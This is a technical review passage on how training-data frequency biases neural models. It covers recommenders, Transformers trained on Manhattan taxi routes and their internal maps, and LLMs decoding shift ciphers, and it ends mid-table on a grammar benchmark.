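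Neural recommenders predict rare items less accurately than they could. *One Sequential Recommendation Model Pretrained from Synthetic Priors Predicts Multiple Datasets* (2026) reports that pretraining on artificial data raised the hit rate for the least popular fifth of items by 49% to 82% over the strongest baseline, but for the most popular fifth by only 3% to 10%. Such gains could come from learning more about rare items as easily as from a weaker tendency to favour popular ones.

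The closest thing to a direct test is a step in Schirmer and colleagues' method. They gave SASRec artificial histories of either random popular items or random niche items, and recorded the average difference in its internal state between the two. Adding this difference to the internal states of real users, in the niche direction, lowered the average log popularity of their recommendations by 22% on Foursquare, 7% on MovieLens-1M and 1% on the other two datasets. So a random set of niche items, which is about as unfamiliar as a history can be, seems to move the model towards niche recommendations rather than back to popular ones, although the effect was tiny on two of the four datasets.

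## Taxi routes: forced detours and the map inside the model

The street map determines which turns are legal on a taxi route, so researchers can force a model off its route and still know which continuations are correct. They can't know this for certain with recommenders, which predict tastes.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on routes through Manhattan. The routes connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014, on a map of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names the origin and destination, lists the turns as compass directions (north, northeast and so on) and ends with an end symbol. The model never receives the map, so it must infer from these sequences where each turn leads.

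One model trained on the shortest path for each ride. Another trained on noisy shortest paths, computed after adding random traffic delays to every street. A third trained on random walks, in which the taxi starts anywhere and turns at random for 3 to 100 moves, and its final location counts as the destination.

All three models did well on ordinary tests. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, they produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

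### Same place, same continuations

Suppose a taxi has to go from a hotel to a station in a small town with five one-way streets.

| From | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| Hotel | East to the bank, north to the park |
| Bank | North to the museum |
| Park | East to the museum |
| Museum | North to the station |

The prefixes "east, north" and "north, east" both bring the taxi to the museum. Vafa and colleagues define the taxi's state as its current intersection plus its destination. Both prefixes lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after each. Vafa and colleagues test for sequence compression by checking whether a model accepts the same continuations after both prefixes.

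The prefixes "east" and "east, north" lead to different places, the bank and the museum. A test of sequence distinction checks whether the model accepts different continuations after each one. North is the only legal next turn at both places, so the test needs continuations of at least two turns. For example, "north, north" is legal from the bank but not from the museum. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that some continuation separates any two distinct states, but that continuation may be long.

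Tests of single moves can therefore be very misleading. In an extreme example from the paper, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A predictor that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

For the compression test on Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues choose a random state and two routes of equal length that lead to it. They generate 30 complete continuations after the first route, using only turns with a probability above 1%. The pair scores zero if any of these turns has a probability of 1% or less after the second route. The final score is the average over many states.

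Distinction has two scores. Both concern continuations that separate two prefixes, meaning that they are acceptable after the first but not after the second:

precision = separating continuations according to the model that also separate the states on the true map / all separating continuations according to the model

recall = separating continuations on the true map that also separate the prefixes according to the model / all separating continuations on the true map

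### Shortest paths against random walks

Vafa and colleagues also forced detours on the models. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. In the adversarial version, the replacement was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination in under 100 moves. A detour is usually an answer-changing edit, because the taxi is now somewhere else and needs different directions.

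| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.12 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% adversarial detours | 66% | 64% | 100% |
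| Valid routes, 10% adversarial detours | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The random-walk model did far better on every measure except ordinary routes. It was larger than the shortest-path model and had more data, but this can't be the main reason. The noisy-path model was just as large and went through its training data five times, for about 8.4 billion tokens in total, while the random-walk model went through its data once. The noisy-path model was still as fragile as the shortest-path model.

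The variety of routes is a better explanation. Random walks wander and double back, so a forced wrong turn resembles ordinary training data. The shortest-path data contains only the most direct routes, so one forced turn can produce a combination of route and destination absent from training, much like a withheld process variant. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. When they replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, a model trained on championship games produced fully legal games 66% of the time, compared with 99% for a model trained on synthetic games.

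The paper does not report what the shortest-path models did after a detour. The failure would be frequent-path bias if the models continued with the turns of the original route, but not if they produced arbitrary turns.

The compression scores depend on the choice of a 1% threshold. For the random-walk model, the score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. But at the lowest threshold the model accepted so many continuations that distinction recall fell to 0.11. The best compromise was a threshold of one in 10,000, which gave 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall.

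### Legal turns and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its true place and follows each route turn by turn, drawing the true street when a turn is legal. When a turn is illegal, it draws a false street to whichever nearby intersection keeps the rest of the route legal for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

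A model can produce such a map even if about 99% of its turns are legal, partly because it can choose a legal turn without tracking its exact position. The roughly 4,500 intersections have only 104 different sets of legal turns, so a model that confuses two intersections will often still choose a legal turn.

Rare errors also add up over a long route. If one turn in a thousand is illegal, about 9% of 99-move rides will contain an illegal turn. Each illegal turn can permanently add a false street to the map. The routes used for the map were also harder because they joined random pairs of intersections. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes between these pairs were invalid.

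But the number of errors does not fully explain the map. When Vafa and colleagues randomly changed turns in correct routes, at the same error rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This may be because the rest of the route still fits the true next intersection after a random change, so the algorithm can account for the error by adding a short false street beside the real one. If a model no longer tracks the taxi's position correctly, the rest of its route may fit a different part of town, and the algorithm then has to add a false street that leads there.

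### Intersections and streets inside the model

The reconstructed map shows the streets that the model's routes imply, but not why the routes go wrong. The model might have learned the wrong streets, or it might have learned the right ones but sometimes fail to track its position on them. To find out which, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026).

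At each of its 48 layers, TaxiGPT represents the route so far as a list of 1,600 numbers, its internal state. For every intersection, the researchers averaged this state over the occasions when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average:

u(intersection) = average state at the intersection − average state everywhere

Each intersection's average is a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. At layer 18, picking the intersection whose average was nearest to the model's current state identified the taxi's position on new rides with 99.7% accuracy.

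Vafa and colleagues had already read the position correctly from the internal state for 99% of examples from this model and 91% from the fragile shortest-path model, but this does not prove that the model uses it. Beckmann and colleagues therefore edited the state. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the internal state and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that was right for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers used random intersections.

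The researchers tested for streets in a similar way. They added an intersection's direction to an otherwise uninformative state, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the internal state) also found the right next intersection 89.2% of the time, even when the taxi was at intersections left out of the probe's training. With more than 4,500 candidates, a random guess would almost never be right, so this is strong evidence for an internal map, though the recovered map is imperfect.

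Part of the model's internal state also represents the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the arrival rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. So the model largely separates making legal moves from making progress toward the destination.

For the shortest-path model, the tests support the original criticism. The averages identified only 12.7% of intersections reliably, and the street probe was right 23.5% of the time. In a separate comparison, a trained probe read the position with 92.3% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only 20.5% of trials. Much of the position information a probe can find may have little influence on the turns the model predicts.

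### How TaxiGPT loses its place

Overlap between the directions that represent intersections may explain why TaxiGPT makes illegal moves even if it has a good map. The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, and it uses only part of that space, with 244 dimensions accounting for 90% of the variation between intersections. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and that of its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, while completely separate directions would be 90 degrees apart.

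A simplified calculation shows how this causes errors. Subtract the average state and split the rest into a signal of strength w, pointing in the direction of the true intersection, and noise at right angles to it. A wrong intersection becomes more active than the true one if

noise toward the wrong intersection > w × (1 − c)

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so that c is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are completely separate. The table shows how much noise is needed for intersections with different overlaps. The signal strengths and overlaps come from Beckmann and colleagues, who restored weak signals to 509 in their repair tests.

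| Signal strength | Noise needed, c = 0.65 | Noise needed, c = 0.38 | Noise needed, c = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 178 | 316 | 468 |
| 360 | 126 | 223 | 331 |
| 244 | 85 | 151 | 224 |
| 171 | 60 | 106 | 157 |

With noise of 160 toward each wrong intersection, none of them wins at the highest signal strength. At a signal strength of 360, only the wrong intersection most similar to the real one can win. At 171, even an almost unrelated intersection can win, and the model may then favour turns that are legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

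The signal is weakest in situations that were rare in training. The median distance between origin and destination was 9 moves on rides like those in the training data and 32 on the rides used for the map. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states on the training-like rides and 5.4% on the map rides, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

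When Beckmann and colleagues replaced a nearby destination with a distant one and kept the origin and turns the same, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. Ideally, the signal would have stayed the same, because the taxi's position had not changed. They suspect that the model learned this adjustment, but its purpose is unclear.

### Why confusing two intersections is often harmless

The overlaps follow a pattern in which intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. They grouped the intersections by their legal moves and averaged the directions in each group. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's.

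This limits the damage because moderate noise tends to confuse the true intersection with a similar one. In the typical harmless error, the signal strength was 360, the overlap was 0.65 and the two intersections had the same legal moves, so the next turn was still legal. In one harmful group, the signal was 244, the overlap was 0.38 and only a third of the legal moves were shared. In the worst group, with a signal of 171, the typical pair had no legal moves in common.

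The model can also recover from errors about its position, because it computes its position from its representations of recent positions, without recomputing the whole route from the origin. When the researchers removed the representations of all past positions on rides of about 30 moves, accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the last six in place, accuracy was 91.7%. Correct earlier positions can therefore help the model correct a later error. TaxiGPT had the wrong intersection on 1.5% of steps, and 68% of these errors disappeared within five moves.

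The packing only keeps the next move legal, so a legal turn may still send the taxi the wrong way if it was chosen for the wrong intersection.

Training on next turns encourages such groups because it rewards legal moves before it rewards an exact position. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through 300,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, they could read the exact set of legal moves from the model's representations for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections themselves. After 10,000 steps, they could read the legal moves for more than 99% of intersections, yet only 29% of detour rides reached their destination, compared with 77% at the end of training. This supports Vafa and colleagues' warning that legal next turns are weak evidence of a good model of the city.

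### Repairing the position

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether weak signals and noise cause the illegal moves by editing the model's internal state just before each failure. They used 20,000 rides between distant points, 8.5% of which included an illegal move. The last column shows how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared when they removed the noise but kept the signal.

| What went wrong | Share of illegal moves | Reduction after removing noise |
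|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with some overlap was most active | 25% | 80% |
| The right intersection was most active, but others still promoted illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A nearly unrelated intersection was most active | 29% | 63% |
| The model was inclined to stop early, and its position was noisy | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal moves were picked by random sampling even though the model had given all illegal moves together a probability below 0.1%.

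Strengthening the signal also helped, removing 56% of the illegal probability when a partly similar intersection was most active and 75% when a nearly unrelated one was. The researchers could also make the model produce illegal moves by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where it had the right position. When they pushed 400 healthy states toward a particular wrong intersection, up to 48% of the preferred moves became illegal, and all of these were legal at the intersection they had chosen. Edits in random directions caused illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

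These tests are good evidence for the mechanism, but each corrects the model's internal state at only one point in a ride. To measure how much of the problem over whole rides is due to a weakly represented position, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection to the internal state after every move.

| Test | Before | With true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
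| Adversarial detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit prevented about two thirds of the failures on long rides, but only a quarter of those on detours and a third of those in the compression test. Its strength was the same throughout, so a stronger edit might prevent more. But other faults probably contribute to the failures on detours, where some rides end because the model stops in the wrong place.

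### Another look at detours and compression

On 10,000 adversarial detour rides, with a 75% chance of a forced turn at each step, TaxiGPT stopped at the destination 63.6% of the time. It made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%.

A single forced turn did not disrupt the model's tracking of its position more than a turn it had generated itself. Forcing the least likely legal turn repeatedly was more disruptive, because such turns usually lead away from the destination and together put the model in unfamiliar situations. On these rides, 32% of states were at least 40 moves from the start and 20 from the destination, compared with 0.4% on rides like those in training.

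Beckmann and colleagues also checked whether low compression scores mean that the model assigns two routes to different places. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the internal state gave the correct intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, during the long continuations.

To confirm this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination.

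| Distance to destination (moves) | Typical length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Both routes gave the correct shared intersection in 419 of the 420 pair-destination combinations. But compression fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the most distant.

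The strictness of the test explains part of the fall. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If disagreements were independent, a rate of one in about 1,400 moves would give a score of 0.167. But length can't explain the whole fall, because the score fell from 0.700 to 0.167 over the last three rows while the continuations stayed about equally long. The rise in illegal moves fits the researchers' explanation that the model loses its position along the way.

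The test can also be too lenient, because two routes may lead to the same wrong continuations. The smaller model scored 0.404 on compression after only 200 training steps, when fewer than 2% of its long rides had no illegal moves.

### Training data or training objective?

A small experiment supports the idea that random walks help a model form a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 4-by-4 grids whose places had new random names each time. One model learned to continue random walks. Another learned to give the shortest path between two places after seeing a walk that visited every place once.

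To find the layer by which each model had encoded the layout, the researchers erased its representations of past directions at different layers. From layer 8 of 12 onward, erasing them no longer affected how the random-walk model completed loops of 4 to 12 moves, which suggests that it had already combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path model depended on the directions at every layer. It solved its own task perfectly but was right on only 3.6% of straight paths across a 5-by-5 grid. Further training with random walks as input made it more flexible, though it still depended on the directions.

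Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the random-walk model's late layers grouped places by their available moves, as TaxiGPT does. However, the models they compared differed in task as well as data, and the shortest-path models received no training signal for the walk itself. Random walks therefore may not explain the whole difference.

Changing the training objective could also help. A Transformer can look back at any earlier turn whenever it needs to, so ordinary training does not force it to summarise the route in one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next turn. Training then minimises

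loss = error in next turn + λ₁ × error in next state + λ₂ × difference in predictions

The last term compares the turn probabilities from the predicted state with those from the real one, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms. The next state is predictable only if the current state contains the information needed to compute it. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both the next turn and the next state perfectly, its current state contains everything in the prefix that is relevant to the future. The proof does not guarantee that two routes to the same intersection produce identical states, because a state that contains everything relevant can also include irrelevant details.

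They trained on the random-walk data and obtained a compression score of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for their own model with ordinary next-turn training. With random detours at 75% of steps, 95% of routes were valid instead of 85%. A model trained to predict several turns at once also reached 95%, but its compression score was 0.64.

The score of 0.71 is not directly comparable with the original 0.50 because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested only destinations within 50 moves. TaxiGPT's results show how much a shorter distance helps. When Beckmann and colleagues retested the two models with the original code, the scores were 0.556 for next-latent prediction and 0.523 for ordinary training. On adversarial detours, the next-latent model reached the destination on 78.5% of rides and the ordinarily trained model on 77.5%.

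Next-latent prediction helped the model track its position more reliably. Its internal state indicated the wrong intersection on 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for ordinary training. But both models did much better on detours than TaxiGPT, which reached the destination on 63.1% of rides, so most of the improvement over TaxiGPT came from something other than the new objective, possibly longer training. The ordinary model also had almost the same compression score as TaxiGPT despite its 14-point lead on detours, so compression is an unreliable way to compare models.

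A better training objective does not make up for narrow data. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models on shortest paths to predict up to eight turns ahead while keeping their predicted internal states close to the real ones. The compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% random detours rose from 69% to 73%. Vafa and colleagues reached 0.50 and 99% on similar tests by training on random walks, without changing the objective.

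### How much is a faithful map worth?

Beckmann and colleagues respond well to the claim that TaxiGPT's map is incoherent. Their edits show that the model uses its representations of intersections, and that it can produce strange routes when it loses track of its position on a largely correct map. The map drawn from its routes is therefore poor evidence of what the model has stored.

Their answer does not change the result of the original test. Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its behaviour, so it recovers the map only if it accepts exactly the legal continuations after every prefix. TaxiGPT does not, whatever its internal state contains. Unfamiliar rides also cannot explain all its mistakes. When origins and destinations came from the same distribution as the training data, more than 95% of routes were valid, but a map reconstructed from 50,000 of them still contained false streets.

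The stored map would also be hard to use for discovery, and discovery was one reason for asking whether such models learn the structure of their world. Beckmann and colleagues needed the real street map to know where the taxi was and to find each intersection's direction, so someone who had only the taxi sequences could not apply their method in the same way.

The explanation matters most for choosing a remedy. The shortest-path model would need more varied routes to learn the streets. TaxiGPT already represents most of them, so Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding to its training data the long, distant rides on which it loses its position. A navigation service could also supply the taxi's true position during the ride, but when they tried a version of this, 28% of rides with adversarial detours still didn't reach the destination. Until such a remedy works, a ride with constant detours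 has about a one in four chance of including an illegal turn, however good the model's internal map is.

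## Ciphers and rare words: when the right answer is an unlikely text

An encoded message has only one correct decoding, unlike a taxi route, where several turns are often legal. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to a after z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode it, the reader moves each letter back 13 places.

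This task separates frequency from difficulty unusually well. The rule is equally simple for all 25 shifts and any text, including nonsense, but some shifts and texts are far more common than others in the web pages that language models train on. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and a shift of 3 appears in many explanations of ciphers because Julius Caesar used it. A shift of 2 is rare. Someone who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so if a model can undo only the shift of 3, frequency is the likely reason.

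### Task, output and input

*Embers of Autoregression* distinguishes three probabilities that may affect a model's accuracy even when a rule fully determines the answer:

- Task probability is the chance that a random piece of training text contains an example of the task.
- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question.
- Input probability is how likely the text is that the model has to work on.

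Task frequency should matter because a model gets more training on common tasks. Output probability should matter whenever the model is uncertain about the answer, because Bayes' rule then gives more weight to answers that are common anyway. Input probability should matter only when the model relies on experience with a particular string, for example if it has seen the encoded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". The paper therefore predicted a weaker effect for inputs than for outputs.

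To vary the probability of the text, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They replaced some words in each sentence with implausible ones of the same length, then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

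| What varied | Task | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift of 3, or of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words, or the second | 76% | 3% |
| Output | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

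On likely sentences, GPT-4 scored at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% for the other 22. Those three shifts were also the most common in a large sample of web text. The size of the shift can't explain the result, since GPT-4 did well on 1 and 3 but poorly on 2. Within the three, however, accuracy doesn't follow frequency. A shift of 13 is by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that its training data may have differed from their sample.

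Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting words alphabetically. In the web sample, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while descending numerical order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

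### Familiar words and famous sayings

To see which wrong answers the models give on unlikely sentences, the researchers changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, then encoded the sentence with a shift of 13. "Own" encodes as "bja" and "owl" as "bjy", so changing one letter of the input changes the correct answer. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the familiar word more often than the correct one.

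This is strong evidence of frequent-path bias, because the letters fully determine the answer and the wrong answers are the common alternative. The same bias would help if the sender had made a typing error.

With rare shifts, GPT-4's answers often had little in common with the original message. Its answers for a shift of 10 were on average 68 character edits away from the right ones, compared with about 3 for a shift of 13, and many were well-known sayings. One message began "We are very careful about the voices", and GPT-4 decoded it as "We are what we repeatedly do", the start of a saying often attributed to Aristotle. The first two words are correct and the third has the right length. GPT-4 may have followed the encoded text that far, then produced the rest of the saying because it was the most likely continuation of the words it had already written. It decoded another message as the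 opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Errors on a shift of 2 had a different pattern. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption" and "how a city council worked" as "how a code breaker worked". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so its overall frequency can't be the cause. The instructions in the prompt mention ciphers, which makes related words more likely, and GPT-4 followed this part of the prefix instead of the encoded text.

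### Separating probability, memory and slips

A model that works through a cipher letter by letter can also make a mistake at any step. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) designed a test to separate these mistakes from the effects of output probability and memorised shifts.

The researchers built seven-letter strings, each from one three-letter token and one four-letter token, so that differences in how the model splits words could not affect the results. They used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each string was, then sorted the strings into five bins by likelihood. The most likely bin contains words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least likely contains nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They encoded 100 strings from each bin with all 25 shifts, which makes 12,500 problems. The prompt showed GPT-4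 how to decode "fgnl" into "stay" one letter at a time.

Each factor predicts a different pattern. If output probability matters, likely strings should be easier at the same shift. If the model has memorised common shifts, accuracy should jump at 13. If it makes random slips, accuracy should fall as the shift grows towards 13 and then recover, because moving one place forward undoes a shift of 25. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 gets each move of one place right 99% of the time. It would then decode a seven-letter string with a shift of n correctly with probability

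0.99^(7 × min(n, 26 − n))

This is 93% for a shift of 1, 43% for 12 and 40% for 13. If slips were the only source of error, 13 would be the hardest shift, whereas memorisation would make it one of the easiest. The other common shifts, 1 and 3, are less informative because they are small, so both explanations would make them easy.

Prabhakar and colleagues found all three patterns in GPT-4, and similar trends in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13 and recovered as the shift approached 25. A logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, showed significant effects of output probability, the frequency of the shift and the number of places to move. Input probability had no significant effect, as expected from the earlier argument, but almost all encoded text is very unlikely, so input probability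 may have varied too little for an effect to be detected.

Some errors were systematic. To undo a shift of 20, you can move back 20 places or forward 6. GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the two methods and moved back 6.

To check whether the arithmetic was too hard, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the same problem in numbers. If a is 0, "fgnl" becomes 5, 6, 13, 11. The first number decodes to (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18, and the full answer is 18, 19, 0, 24. GPT-4 was almost perfect on this version at every shift. On the letter version, it averaged 32% with written steps and scored zero at most shifts without them.

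GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic. But the number version removes two difficulties at once, because the model does not have to know each letter's place in the alphabet or write a string that resembles a familiar word. Another prompt supplied the letters' positions and the formula but still asked for a word. GPT-4 did better with this prompt than with letters alone, but its accuracy still jumped at 13, so knowing the alphabet was only part of the problem.

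### When the answer departs from the steps

The next table compares GPT-4's written steps with its final answers for the likeliest and least likely bins. Each row covers 100 strings.

| Shift | Strings | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 53 |
| 4 | Unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 8 |
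| 13 | Likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 70 |
| 13 | Unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 26 |

At either shift, accuracy was about 45 points higher for likely strings than for unlikely ones. It was 17 or 18 points higher at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, even though 13 requires more than three times as many moves per letter. The true benefit of memorisation is probably larger, because the additional errors at 13 offset part of it.

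The second column of results shows the bias most directly, because when the steps were right, GPT-4 only had to join the letters it had just written. At a shift of 4, it got this wrong for 14 of 21 unlikely strings but only 7 of 26 likely ones. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that writes the letters S, T, A and Z but then answers STAY.

The same tendency corrected many mistakes. At a shift of 4, when GPT-4's steps were wrong, it still gave the right answer for 34 of 74 likely strings but only 1 of 79 unlikely ones. Wrong steps preceded 55 of its 70 right answers for likely strings at a shift of 13. The researchers suggest that, for this shift, GPT-4 had also memorised a direct link from the encoded text to the answer. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were right.

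GPT-4's accuracy still depended on writing out the decoded letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell to about the level it had reached without written steps. But accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers put errors in the worked example, either by replacing the letters in its steps with random ones or by showing a shift of 14 and describing it as a shift of 13. GPT-4 seems to have used the example mainly as a format to follow.

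### Models trained to reason

Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the others in these two studies. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model with extra training in extended reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on its preview version. On ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was among the likeliest sentences and 47% when it was among the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 but was still sensitive to output probability.

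The effect of task frequency on accuracy had almost disappeared in o1, but it returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1 was more accurate at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also more accurate at decoding shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the text was less likely.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens on some rare tasks than on their common counterparts, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. This happened when it joined the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) rather than the first (100%), and when it worked with rare cipher shifts rather than common ones. In the other three pairs of tasks, the number of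 tokens hardly differed.

Longer reasoning makes rare cases slower and more expensive, but it is not an error and may be why o1 did so well on rare tasks.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, describe one way an unlikely answer can lengthen a model's reasoning. They gave models real English words and nonsense words to decode. On the nonsense problems, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, often treated the decoded text as a possible mistake, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with the one nonsense text the researchers gave it, but decoded it correctly after a long chain of thought.

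Such doubts are usually sensible. People rarely encode nonsense, so a decoded text that makes no sense normally means something has gone wrong. It therefore makes sense for a model to check the letters, but a good predictor should accept the nonsense once it has confirmed them.

Musawi and Lu also tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but wrote out the letters when decoding. At a shift of 3, it decoded 100% of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense texts. At a shift of 9, the figures were 68% and 32%. When they asked it to write a program instead, every program worked, for both English and nonsense. A user who needs a reliable decoder can have the model write the code and run it, because the program's output doesn't depend on how probable the decoded text is.

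Rare shifts alone no longer cause much trouble for good reasoning models. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on the likeliest bin from the 2024 study, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words. o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting, missing 10 of 625. But the test left out unlikely text, where o1's accuracy had fallen by half even though it scored well on likely text.

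A test from November 2026 examines the preference for common shifts on its own. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so whatever preference remains comes from the model and the wording of the question. The researchers averaged the models' log probabilities over many strings, which gives approximately

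preference for shift k ∝ exp(average of log p(k | string))

All three models assigned more probability to some shifts than to others. The larger of the two Gemma 3 models concentrated its probability on a single low shift, which the researchers connect with Caesar's shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely.

A preference for a shift of 3 is reasonable if a person chose the cipher, because people choose 3 more often. It becomes a bias if it persists when the text clearly indicates a different shift. Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested this, but their method could measure the prior separately from the model's response to evidence.

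### Rare words on both sides

In the cipher tests, an unlikely right answer competes with more likely wrong ones. If both alternatives are equally unlikely, rarity may do little harm. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability:

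log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) > 0

The pairs come from BLiMP, an established benchmark that covers 67 types of grammatical contrast. White and Arase generated new pairs using nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, with 1,000 pairs for each type of contrast in each band. The median word in the most common band is about 160 times as frequent as the median word in the rarest.

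The invented probabilities below show why a rare word doesn't necessarily change the comparison. Each entry is the probability of "this" or "these" multiplied by the probability of the noun after it.

| Noun | "This" + noun | "These" + noun | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
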